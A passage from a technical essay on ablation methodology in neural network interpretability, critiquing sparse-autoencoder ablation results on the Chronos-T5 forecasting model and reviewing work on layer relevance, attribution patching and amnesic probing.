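The shuffled change is an imperfect control because it can put large values into coordinates that are normally small. If that makes it more harmful than an ordinary change of the same size, the content effect will be underestimated. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which leaves each coordinate's magnitude unchanged. The content effect in MambaVision stayed near zero.

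Ablation studies of language models also need controls. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical phenomenon reduced performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units. Without the random-unit comparison, a reader might attribute the whole 7.88% to a loss of grammatical ability.

### Removing a feature through an autoencoder

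Ablating an SAE feature sets its activation to zero, which is a more natural value for a feature than for a neuron. A TopK autoencoder with 8,192 features and k = 64, for example, leaves at least 8,128 of them at zero on any input. But zero is still unusual for a feature that is active on almost every input.

The baseline is harder to get right, because the network now runs on the reconstruction x̂ and not on the layer state x. Let e be the reconstruction error, x − x̂. If feature j has activation z_j and direction d_j, the ablated vector is

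x̂ − z_j d_j

and its difference from the original state is

−z_j d_j − e

Ablating a feature from an autoencoder's reconstruction removes both the feature and everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so comparing the ablated output with the intact model's output measures the two losses together.

Suppose the intact model has a forecast error of 3.0, and the error rises to 5.0 when the model runs on the full reconstruction. Ablating feature A gives an error of 5.2, and ablating feature B gives 4.8. Compared with the intact model, the ablations seem to raise the error by 2.2 and 1.8, so both features look important. Compared with the reconstruction, ablating A raises the error by 0.2 and ablating B lowers it by 0.2. If all the features in a layer seem about equally important, a shared reconstruction error may be the reason.

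There are two remedies. The experimenter can use the model running on x̂ as the baseline, which cancels the shared loss. This has the drawback that the network is already working from a damaged state, where it may respond to the missing feature differently than it normally would. Alternatively, the experimenter can add e back before continuing:

x̂ − z_j d_j + e = x − z_j d_j

Now only the feature is missing, so the intact model is the right baseline. But e may contain traces of the property the feature represents, which the autoencoder failed to assign to any feature. Those traces stay in the network, so the feature can look less important than the property. Mishra's formula subtracts the original model's error from the ablated model's, so the published changes seem to include any damage from reconstruction.

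### Direct and total effects

In the first toy network, layer 2 added the same amount whatever it received, but real layers respond to their input. Suppose layer 2 instead adds half of what it receives. The input supplies 2 and layer 1 adds 3, so layer 2 receives 5 and adds 2.5, and the output is 7.5. Without layer 1, layer 2 receives 2 and adds 1, so the output is 3. The total effect of layer 1 is therefore 7.5 − 3 = 4.5.

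To find the direct effect, we remove layer 1 but hold layer 2's contribution at its original 2.5. The output then falls by 3, to 4.5. The remaining 1.5 of the total effect passes through layer 2. Ordinary ablation measures total effects because it lets the change affect all later layers.

Guo and colleagues used this technique on the early feed-forward component that mattered for factual questions. They swapped its output as before but held the late layers' contributions at their original values. This undid 82% of the swap's effect on the model's output. Most of the early component's influence therefore passes through later layers, mainly their feed-forward components, rather than travelling along the residual stream unchanged.

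In Chronos-T5, every encoder layer affects the forecast indirectly, through the decoder. We can still ask how much of a layer's effect on the encoder's output is direct. For the last encoder layer, the entire effect on that output is direct.

### Removing a layer, and why a small change can matter

Layer removal sets f_l to zero, so that h_l = h_(l-1). This is the same as zero ablation of the layer's contribution, and it removes the layer's average output along with its variation. That doesn't matter if the goal is a smaller model, since deleting the layer removes its average too. But it is a weakness in studies of what information the layer adds, which should also test replacing the contribution with its mean.

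Testing every layer this way is slow, so many researchers estimate the damage from the angle between a layer's input and output. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual score is

score = 1 − cosine similarity of h_(l-1) and h_l

averaged over positions and inputs. A layer that hardly changes the direction of the stream gets a score near zero, and people take it to be dispensable.

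Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that scores based on cosine similarity are a poor guide to a layer's importance. They prove that for any set of labelled inputs and any score above zero, however small, there is a decoder-only transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and removing that layer reduces accuracy from 100% to 0%.

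The proof requires that later layers amplify a small change and that some parts of the stream don't affect the output. Suppose the stream holds three numbers, (10, 0, 0), and the output depends only on the second. One layer adds 0.1 to the second number, which barely changes the vector's angle and gives the layer a score of about 0.00005. A later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000, making it 100. Without the first layer, it would have stayed at 0. Hinostroza and colleagues call this amplification a snowball effect. A layer that adds 10 to the third number turns the vector by about 45 degrees and gets a score of about 0.29, but removing it doesn't change the output.

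The theorem shows only that such a network can exist. To see how often the problem occurs in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed the middle layers of three decoder-only language models, OLMo, Mistral and Pythia, one at a time and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average.

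They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 layers to rank, even a good measure would often be off by a place or two, so the 53.6% they count as substantial errors is a fairer figure.

Hinostroza and colleagues propose using the actual loss of accuracy instead:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

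Any accuracy below chance counts as equal to chance. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a layer whose removal reduces accuracy from 85% to 55% has a relevance of 1 − (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5. A negative value means the model does better without the layer.

By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematical instructions but by only about 1% on a set of programming instructions. Removing block 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematical set and reduced it by about 6% on the programming set. Cosine similarity varied much less between datasets, which had led earlier researchers to conclude that the same layers matter for every task.

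The disadvantage of the accuracy measure is that it needs one run through the data per layer, while cosine similarity needs one run for all layers together. When Hinostroza and colleagues used each measure to choose which quarter of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to delete, cosine similarity took under nine minutes on average and the accuracy measure took 4.6 hours.

The argument about amplification applies to encoders as well as decoder-only models, because an encoder's later layers can also amplify small changes. However, the correlations might well be different in encoders.

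### One part at a time, or several together

The effects of removing parts one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them all. In the toy network where layer 2 adds half of what it receives, removing layer 1 lowers the output by 4.5 and removing layer 2 lowers it by 2.5, for a total of 7. Removing both leaves only the 2 from the input, a loss of 5.5. The total is higher because removing either layer also removes the part of the output that needs both, so adding the two losses includes that part twice.

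Redundancy can hide a feature's importance when features are removed one at a time. If two features each hold the value 3 and a later layer uses whichever is larger, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the value the layer uses by 3. Both features would therefore look useless in a list of single-feature effects.

Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type at once from MambaVision did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded far less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks carried together. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, shuffling reproduced most of the compounding when it kept the two blocks' changes aligned with each other.

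Ablating one component at a time can miss backup components, which take over when other components are missing, and changing the replacement value doesn't solve this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well ablation finds these components in GPT-2 small, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablation scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on whether the replacement was zeros, a mean, a value from another input or random noise. A method based on joint ablation scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with the same four replacements.

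Testing all combinations is impossible, since even 64 features have more than 2,000 pairs and over 40,000 triples. In practice, researchers remove growing groups of features in a fixed order, so a feature's apparent effect depends on which others were removed before it.

### Estimating many effects at once

Even single ablations are expensive in a large autoencoder. A dictionary of 8,192 features for each of 24 layers would require 196,608 of them, each with its own run through the data. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a calculation from the slope of the output:

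estimated effect = (replacement value − current value) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the output changes when the component changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components, so the method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each input.

The estimate is exact if the output is linear between the two values, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 and feeds a unit whose output equals its input up to 5 and stays at 5 above that. The slope at 8 is zero, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is zero, but setting the feature to zero would reduce the unit's output from 5 to 0.

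Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, checked attribution patching on 1,000 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a decoder-only language model. Its rank correlation with exact patching was 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5% of features. But its correlation with zero ablation was only 0.36, and its correlation with mean ablation, 0.19, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ranking features by attribution patching therefore gives a different order from ranking them by the effects of ablation.

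### Comparing layers at different depths

Ablating a feature may lower accuracy by 5 units at layer 12 and by 2 at layer 24 even if layer 12 is no more important. The vectors may be shorter at layer 12, so that a change of the same size is relatively larger there. The layers in between may amplify or dampen the change. The autoencoder may also reconstruct one layer less accurately, which adds more error to every ablation at that layer.

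Some positions in a network are also more fragile than others. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found that the positions of the attention blocks were several times more sensitive to a change of the same relative size than the positions of the Mamba blocks. In each stage, all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks. Comparing raw damage could therefore make attention seem to contribute more, when the difference comes from the blocks' positions.

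A layer's average effect per feature also depends on how many features are active. If two layers influence the forecast equally but one spreads that influence over ten times as many features, its average effect per feature will be about a tenth as large. This could make a layer with many nameable features look unimportant in single-feature tests. Removing the same fraction of each layer's active features, rather than the same number, would make the comparison fairer, as would adjusting for the total size of the change.

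Sarkar and Deka give an idea of how much raw scores can vary. They used attribution patching to score 16,384 SAE features at each of eight layers of Gemma-2-2B, and asked how high a feature had to score to be in the top 2%. The threshold fell from 0.000227 at layer 1 to 0.0000113 at layer 23, a 20-fold drop. A fixed threshold taken from layer 1 would therefore pick out far fewer than 2% of the features at layer 23. (A caption in the paper says that a fixed threshold would count too many features in late layers, but falling scores imply that it would count too few.)

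Sarkar and Deka attribute the drop to weaker slopes at greater depth, so it doesn't show that late layers matter less. The scale of the scores also seems to depend on how they ran the experiment, since the top-2% threshold for layer 12 is about 12 times higher in their comparison of two model sizes than in their main experiment. And the results come from a decoder-only model, in which layer 23 is close to the output, unlike the last encoder layer of Chronos-T5-Large.

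The study also defines a layer's causal dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in the layer state that can influence the output. For each input, the matrix J contains the change in each output score when the layer state moves slightly along each of its dimensions, and the causal dimensionality is the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over inputs. Computing this exactly would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated it by counting the features that scored above a threshold in autoencoders of different sizes.

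Increasing the dictionary at layer 12 64-fold, from 16,384 features to 1,048,576, raised the number of features that fired 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number whose score passed the threshold only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. Features with a measurable effect did not increase in proportion to features that could be named, which is relevant to any argument that a layer with many nameable features must be important.

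The starting figure of 328 is 2% of 16,384 because Sarkar and Deka set the threshold to select the top 2%. They recalculated the threshold for each layer and each model, so they also got 328 at all eight layers and in the larger Gemma-2-9B. These matching counts therefore can't show whether causal dimensionality stays constant with depth or model size. When they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model, it selected 336 features. This is better evidence on model size, but it only shows that the scores have similar distributions at one layer of each model.

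The evidence for slower growth in causally active features is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. When a larger dictionary splits a feature, each part can fall below a fixed threshold even though the direction they share matters as much as before. Sarkar and Deka also decided in advance that the ratio should stay below 10 for at least four of five thresholds. It did for only three, reaching 12.26 and 21.42 at the two loosest, so they report the test as failed. An appendix gives ratios between 4.0 and 4.7 for a similar range of thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

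The choice of autoencoders mattered even more. The main result comes from a set in which the average number of features active at once stayed the same across dictionary sizes. In a second set, where that number varied, the count of causally active features rose from 328 to 28,801, far faster than the dictionary grew. Sarkar and Deka reasonably regard the second set as confounded, but the difference between the sets means that the 4.35 figure applies to one way of training autoencoders.

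The estimate of the causal dimensionality, 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, depends on the count levelling off as dictionaries grow. The measured count fell from 328 to 171 over the first two doublings in dictionary size, but then nearly doubled in the last one, from 763 to 1,427, so it doesn't appear to be levelling off. One of the 95% intervals runs from 545 to 5,130, well past the maximum that the definition allows.

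Sarkar and Deka also directly compared causal effect and meaning in a small test of 40 features. A language model rated each feature's coherence from 1 to 5. The 20 features with the highest causal scores averaged 0.15 points lower than the 20 controls, but this difference is too small to mean much with so few features and a single automated rater.

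## The Chronos-T5 experiment and what its numbers support

Mishra's workshop paper *Dissecting Chronos* measured semantic richness and causal importance at the same layers of one deep encoder. It concluded that the semantically richest layer did not contain the most important features. The measurements support part of that conclusion, but not everything the paper's summary claims.

### What the experiment did

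Chronos-T5-Large has 710 million parameters and 24 encoder layers. Mishra trained autoencoders at six places in the model, including encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23. Blocks are numbered from 0, so these three are a quarter of the way through the encoder, halfway through and at the end. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 8,192 features, at most 64 of which could be active at one position.

The labels came from synthetic series with known properties, and the ablations used real data from the ETT collection, which contains load and oil temperature readings from electricity transformers. Mishra ran 392 single-feature ablations through the autoencoders and recorded how much each one raised the CRPS above the original model's.

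Chronos-T5 produces a forecast as a set of sampled futures, and for samples the CRPS is

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ average |X − X′|

Here y is the value that occurred, and X and X′ are samples drawn independently from the forecast. The first term is the average absolute error. The second gives credit for spread, so that a model isn't penalised for producing an uncertain forecast. If a forecast consists of the values 98 and 102 and the outcome is 105, the average error is 5, the credit is 1 and the CRPS is 4. The score is in the units of the series unless rescaled.

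Mishra also ablated features cumulatively, recording the error as the set of removed features grew. The table gives the main results. The feature counts, firing rates and effective numbers of concepts are not in the paper but follow from its figures.

| | Block 5 | Block 11 | Block 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a label | 4.9% (about 400) | 25.8% (about 2,110) | 59.8% (about 4,900) |
| Active features | 4.8% (about 390) | 23.3% (about 1,910) | 54.0% (about 4,420) |
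| Positions at which an average active feature fires | 16% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Effective number of concepts | 7.8 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Median CRPS increase per feature | smallest | middle | largest |
| Maximum CRPS increase per feature | middle | 38.61, the largest | smallest |
| Error over the cumulative ablation | 7.05 to 21.54 | 2.61 to 25.32 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

All 392 ablations raised the CRPS, which Mishra takes as confirmation that every feature tested is causally relevant. In the cumulative runs, which removed more and more features, the error tripled at block 5 and rose almost tenfold at block 11, but it fell by a quarter at block 23, the last encoder layer. When Mishra repeated the block 23 test with 200 features, the error stayed flat.

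Mishra interprets these results as a hierarchy in which early encoder layers represent low-level frequency features, middle layers hold the critical features, which detect changes, and the last layer compresses a rich set of temporal concepts that matter less to the forecast. Mishra infers from this that Chronos-T5 relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than recognising periodic patterns.

The paper calls the improvement at block 23 paradoxical, and describing the layer as less important doesn't explain it. If the decoder didn't use a group of features, removing them would leave the error unchanged. A fall in the error needs another explanation, such as features that worsen the decoder's predictions or a problem with the measurement.

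### Three layers can't establish a trend

If richness and importance were inversely related, ablation would do less damage in layers with more labelled features. We can check this by ranking the three layers on each measure and calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With three layers and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

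Mishra doesn't calculate these correlations, but they follow from the published figures:

| Measure of importance | Rank correlation with labelled share |
|---|---|
| Median effect of one feature | 1 |
| Mean effect of one feature | 0.5 |
| Maximum effect of one feature | −0.5 |
| Growth in error over the cumulative ablation | −0.5 |

Whether causal importance rises or falls with semantic richness depends on the statistic. Ablating a typical feature does more damage at the layers with more labelled features, and both the median and the mean are higher at block 23 than at block 5. Only the maximum and the cumulative runs rank block 5 above block 23, and even these do not show a fully inverse relation. An inverse relation would make block 5, which has by far the fewest labelled features, the most important of the three layers, but block 11 exceeds it on both measures.

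None of these correlations is strong evidence of a trend in either direction. Three layers can be ranked in six ways, so a perfect positive correlation would occur by chance one time in six, and so would a perfect negative one. The experiment also left 21 of the 24 encoder layers unmeasured, so a peak at block 11 could belong to a broad region of important layers, or block 12 could look quite different.

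The median and the maximum disagree because the effects are distributed very differently at different depths. A few features at block 11 do enormous damage, but the median feature there does less than the median feature at block 23. Which layer matters more therefore depends on whether we compare the worst features or the typical ones, and the paper's conclusion depends on comparing the worst.

The median is also hard to interpret, because Mishra measured each effect relative to the original model, so every figure includes the damage that the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction does to the forecast. If most features have little effect of their own, the median effect at a layer roughly equals that damage. The median might therefore rise with depth only because the autoencoders at deeper layers disrupted the forecast more.

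### Labelled share may measure how much of the dictionary is in use

The share of features that were labelled follows the share that were active so closely that it adds almost no information. The labelled share is also slightly higher at every block, so about 475 of the labelled features at block 23 must have been missing from the count of active ones. The synthetic series used for labelling may have activated some features that the data used for the activity count did not.

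So few features may have been active at block 5 because the layer represents fewer things, which would make it semantically poorer. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have trained badly there. About 95% of its dictionary was unused, whereas Gao and colleagues reported at most 90% in language models trained without measures to prevent dead features. Mishra did restart dead features, but the restarts may have worked less well at some layers than others. Training several autoencoders per layer, with different starting values and dictionary sizes, would show how stable the 4.8% is.

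The experiment also has no control for features that come from the data rather than from what the model learned. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random, untrained weights. The same could easily happen with time series. A level shift in the input produces a level shift in almost anything computed from it, so some directions in an untrained Chronos would probably correlate with level shifts too. Running the labelling procedure on an untrained copy of the encoder would show how many of the 4,900 labelled features at block 23 depend on training.

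If we measure richness by variety instead, block 11 clearly ranks last. Block 5 ranks first, but its effective number of concepts is too close to block 23's for us to be confident in their order.

On this measure, block 11 has the lowest richness and the largest maximum and cumulative effects, which looks more like an inverse relation than anything the labelled share shows. But blocks 5 and 23 have nearly equal variety, and ablation triples the error at one and doesn't raise it at the other, so variety doesn't predict importance either. The claim that the last encoder layer is the semantically richest holds for the number of labelled features but is doubtful for the range of concepts.

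### The identical effects at block 23

In the 200-feature run at block 23, removing a single feature raised the error by an average of 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It is strange for the effects to be so similar, because the features differ in how often they fire and their labels cover most of the ten concepts.

The cost of reconstruction, which all the features at a layer share, would explain this easily. If reconstruction raises the CRPS by c, and removing feature i changes it by a further e_i, then

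recorded effect of feature i = c + e_i

If c is about 2.37, the features' own effects are close to zero, with a spread of about 0.03. Some e_i could be negative, and every ablation at this block would still raise the recorded error because of the reconstruction alone.

The flat cumulative run fits this explanation too. If the 2.37 rise in CRPS comes from a source common to all removals, the first removal already includes all of it and later removals add almost nothing. If each of the 200 features instead added 2.37 on its own, removing all of them would raise the CRPS by 474. Redundancy makes simple addition unlikely, but it also implies that removing a single feature should do little, because the others would compensate. It is hard to see how each feature could be necessary on its own while the cumulative run stays flat.

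Another possible explanation is that the decoder falls back on the same poor forecast after any disturbance of the encoder's output, however small. That would also produce equal single effects and a flat cumulative run. An experimenter could distinguish this from a shared reconstruction error by subtracting the feature from the original vector instead of from the reconstruction. The effect of the reconstruction error would then disappear, while the fallback forecast would remain.

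Mishra reports no separate score for the model running on the unaltered reconstruction, so we can't settle the matter from the published figures. The missing measurement needs only one more run per layer. Mishra might have recorded it by accident, since ablating a feature that never fires on the test data leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the recorded effect is c.

### How other studies separate the two costs

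A newer evaluation protocol for forecasting models includes the comparison that Mishra's results lack. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, define a feature's effect as the error with that feature removed from the reconstruction minus the error with the full reconstruction, so the error that reconstruction adds to both cancels. They also subtract the feature's contribution directly from the original vector to check whether the effect depends on going through the autoencoder. They describe the first quantity as a measure of sensitivity to one particular intervention, not as an estimate of the feature's causal effect.

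Liu and Xie also measure how much reconstruction alone changes a forecast. Their main tests use PatchTST, an encoder that forecasts from short overlapping patches of a series. They take the mean squared difference between the forecasts with and without the autoencoder and divide it by the variance of the forecasts. On ETTh1, an hourly dataset from the ETT collection, this was 1.1% for a TopK autoencoder and 0.5% for their own design, which they fine-tune partly to preserve the forecast. TopK had the highest or second-highest value of the five designs on all four datasets.

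Those autoencoders had an easier task than Mishra's because they used about 256 active features out of 2,048 at each position, whereas Mishra allowed 64 out of 8,192. Their percentages also measure how far the forecast moved, which can happen without its error changing. These results show that reconstruction has a measurable effect on forecasts even under favourable conditions, but they don't establish the size of that effect in Chronos.

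Yıldırım also used PatchTST, but with a single layer, and replaced the activations inside the feed-forward part with their reconstructions. This changed the mean squared error of the forecasts by between −1.0% and +3.3%, depending on the dataset, forecast length and dictionary size, so a reconstruction can slightly improve a forecast.

Replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction probably degrades the forecasts little in this experiment, because the feed-forward activations affect only one addition to the residual stream and leave the rest unchanged. Mishra replaced the whole state of the stream, which at block 23 is the decoder's only source of information about the history.

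*TimeSAE* studied the residual stream of MOMENT-1-large with an autoencoder that explained 79% of the variance, leaving 21% as reconstruction error. Mishra gives no comparable figure for Chronos. Suppose that the Chronos autoencoder also left 21% unexplained, and that its 64 active features contributed equally and at right angles. Each feature would then account for about 1.2% of the variance, and the reconstruction error would be about four times as long as one feature's contribution, since length scales with the square root of variance. Under those assumptions, an ablation that removes one feature from the reconstruction would mostly measure the effect of the reconstruction error rather than the effect of removing the feature.

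### The improvement that didn't repeat

The fall from 3.62 to 2.73 at block 23 is Mishra's most striking result, and the one most affected by the choice of baseline. The three cumulative runs start at 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62, but these values would be identical if every run had started from the intact model on the same series. The starting values must therefore reflect something else, perhaps the reconstruction, the removal of the first features or a different selection of test data.

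The improvement is therefore relative to the run's own starting point. If the autoencoder's reconstruction worsens the forecast and some features in it carry part of the distortion, removing those features could repair some of the damage without restoring the intact model's forecast quality. To show that Chronos-T5 forecasts better without these features, the experimenter would have to remove them from the original vector and compare the result with the original model.

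Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the fall unless the first run was far noisier than the 200-feature run. The drop of 0.89 is about 30 times the standard deviation of the single-feature effects in the 200-feature run. But the error stayed flat in that run, so the result may depend on which features Mishra removed, the order of removal, or the stretches of data used. Together, the two runs support the statement that joint ablation at block 23 did little harm, but they don't establish that it helps.

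The CRPS can also fall without the forecasts getting closer to the truth, because it is the samples' average miss minus a credit for their spread. Suppose all samples are 98 and the outcome is 105. The CRPS is 7. If removing features moves half the samples to 94 and half to 102, the average miss is still 7, but the credit for spread is now 2 and the CRPS falls to 5. Features at block 23 might make the forecasts too confident, in which case removing them would improve the stated uncertainty and leave the central forecast unchanged. Reporting the error of the median forecast next to the CRPS would show whether the central forecast improved or only the spread did.

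### Whether the damaging features detect changes

Mishra describes the critical features at block 11 as change detectors but doesn't report the labels of the features that did the most damage. The description seems to rest on the overall mix of labels at that layer, where features for level shifts and similar changes are common.

The mix of labels at block 11 is too varied to show which label a particular feature has. With ten concepts and an effective number of 4.4, the most common label could cover anywhere from about 23% of the labelled features to about 63%, the upper limit being the case in which the other nine concepts share the remainder equally. If a feature's label had no bearing on its effect, guessing the most common label for the feature that produced the 38.61 would be wrong at least 37% of the time. Several labels may count as kinds of change, which would improve the odds, but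 looking up the feature's label would be better than estimating the odds.

Even the correct label would leave some doubt, because the labels come from synthetic series, while the damage was measured on readings from electrical transformers (the ETT data). If a feature labelled for level shifts really responds to high values, its main role on the ETT data could be to represent the overall level of the series. Removing it would then cause severe damage for a reason unrelated to change.

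The second half of the claim, that Chronos-T5 doesn't rely on periodic patterns, has less support. Seasonality was the most common label at block 23, so its share must be at least one divided by the effective number of labels, which here is 14%, or about 680 features. Removing one of these features leaves hundreds of others that also respond to regular cycles, so we would expect a small effect whether or not the forecast depends on seasonality. Testing the claim would require removing all the seasonal features together, then removing an equally large group with other labels, and comparing the damage on series with strong daily cycles.

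Liu and Xie ran a small version of the kind of test needed for change detectors. They chose features whose activation followed a measurable property of the input, such as its slope or volatility, and paired each with a control feature that fired about as often but followed the property less closely. They then removed each feature from the reconstruction and compared how much the forecasts changed.

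For features shared by all the variables, removing the one that followed the property changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing its control. For features specific to one variable, the ratio was 3.0 on one dataset but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two. Each comparison used 12 samples on which the feature was highly active, and the features were selected examples, so the ratios don't describe features in general. A similar comparison at block 11 of Chronos, with change detectors matched to other features, would test Mishra's interpretation directly.

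### The large effects at blocks 5 and 11

The reconstruction cost doesn't explain the largest effects at blocks 5 and 11. If every feature at a layer carries the same cost c, it cancels when we compare two features from that layer:

(c + e_i) − (c + e_j) = e_i − e_j

Ablating a few features individually at blocks 5 and 11 increased the error far more than ablating the typical feature at the same block. Any error the autoencoder itself adds is common to these ablations, so it doesn't explain the differences. During the cumulative runs, the error grew by 14.49 at block 5 and by 22.71 at block 11. The autoencoder's error doesn't explain this growth either, because it is present from start to finish.

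No feature at block 23 had a comparable effect. If 200 values have a standard deviation of 0.03, none can lie more than about 0.5 from their average. So none of the 200 features can have raised the CRPS by more than about 2.9, including the increase presumed to come from reconstruction. The largest effect at block 11 was 13 times that limit.

The 200 features make up about 4.5% of the roughly 4,420 active ones in block 23, so whether the result extends to the whole block depends on how representative they were. If they were a random sample, finding no large effect among them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with large effects for up to 1.5% of the block's active features, or about 65. One of those could easily be as damaging as the worst feature at block 11. If the sample favoured the most active features, it was probably more likely to include the important ones, and the evidence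 against a heavy tail would be stronger.

Firing rates offer another partial explanation for the difference between layers. At most 64 features fire at each position. Block 5 has 390 active features, so the average one fires at 16% of positions, or about 83 times in a history of 512 values. At block 23, which has 4,420 active features, the average is about seven times. Removing one feature from block 5 therefore alters the stream at more than ten times as many positions, which could do more damage even if each alteration mattered equally.

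That can't account for everything. Features at block 5 fire almost five times as often as those at block 11, but block 11 had the larger maximum and the larger cumulative growth. Block 11's features fire on average only 2.3 times as often as those at block 23, a much smaller gap than the one between their largest effects. But individual features can differ greatly from these averages, and the feature that produced the 38.61 may fire nearly everywhere. Such a feature would resemble a constant that later layers depend on, and setting it to zero could disrupt them regardless of what information it carried.

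The size of the effect makes this worry reasonable. The CRPS can never exceed the average absolute error, so an increase of 38.61 means the altered forecasts were off by at least that much on average, in whatever units Mishra used. If these were degrees of oil temperature, which rarely rises above 50 in the ETT data, the forecasts were wrong by most of the variable's range, which would mean the model had stopped working on at least some series. Replacing the feature's activation with its average instead of zero would help show whether the forecast depends on the information the feature carries or only on its usual level of activity.

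The ablations altered the layer state at block 11, not block 11's own contribution to it. The finding is therefore compatible with the work of Bao and colleagues, who found redundant components in the intermediate layers of several time-series foundation models. A feature written at block 3 could be essential at block 11 even if the layers in between could be skipped.

### Follow-up work

No one appears to have repeated the ablations. The conference's page for the paper has the abstract but no reviews or code, and later papers cite the result without testing it. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* mentions the experiment in one sentence, saying that it revealed causal feature hierarchies. Yıldırım lists the paper among the most closely related work but studies a much smaller model trained separately for each dataset.

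In that model, Yıldırım multiplied the activations of the ten most active features for each dataset by five. This moved the forecasts by only 0.03 on average and never by more than 0.06, on series scaled to a standard deviation of about one. These small shifts don't contradict the large effects in Chronos, because Yıldırım amplified features inside a feed-forward network, while Mishra deleted them from the residual stream. But they do mean we can't assume that every forecasting encoder has a heavy tail of critical features.

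Mishra presents the work as the first use of sparse autoencoders on a time-series foundation model, but the 2026 programme of the same conference, ICLR, included at least two others, *TimeSAE* and *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*. According to Yıldırım, the latter studied Chronos-2 and also found sparse features that matched coherent temporal patterns. Both papers add support for the idea that forecasting models contain features people can name. Chronos-2 would be a useful second case for the ablations because it has no decoder to compensate for damage or amplify it.

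## Whether the features that carry meaning are the ones the model uses

A layer may clearly encode a property that the model does not use. Training rewards information that improves predictions, but this does not imply that every encoded property is useful or that removing it would make the output worse. If it did, the layers with the most nameable features would also be the most causally important, and Mishra's result for the last encoder layer of Chronos-T5-Large would be an anomaly.

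Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, so it strengthens information that reduces the error. When information has no effect on the error, the slope is zero, and training neither strengthens nor removes it. A layer can therefore encode a property the model doesn't use, either because it arrived with the input or because it is a by-product of another computation. Even when the model does use a property, removing one copy may do no harm if the property is stored redundantly.

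### Properties the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a particular property could not help. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They trained comparison models on an equal number of ordinary examples and probed both sets of models for tense.

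The probes did almost equally well after the past-only training and the ordinary training. For an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, their accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where guessing gives 50%. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same encoder started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Training does not push a model to remove a property that never varies, so this is an easy case for incidental encoding. A second experiment used a property that did vary. The model had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Detection got worse as they shrank the encoder's hidden state, while accuracy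 on the main task stayed about the same. This suggests that useless information survives partly because the encoder has spare capacity.

These experiments refute the general rule that whatever a probe can read is useful. They don't show how much of the information in a transformer layer is incidental, because the encoders were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors.

### Erasing a property from BERT

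Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the last step of the argument on a transformer. Amnesic probing erases a property from a layer state and measures how the model's predictions change. To erase it, they trained a linear classifier to predict the property and removed from every vector the component along the classifier's direction w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

For example, if w is (1, 1) and x is (3, 1), then w·x is 4, w·w is 2, and x′ is (1, −1). The product w·x′ is zero, as it is for every vector projected this way, so this classifier now gives them all the same output. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no classifier is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

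Deleting directions does some damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. They counted a property as used only if erasing it did more harm than the control. They tested the last layer of BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, by measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word. Its accuracy started at 94% because the input included the words it had to predict.

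| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy after erasing the property | BERT's accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
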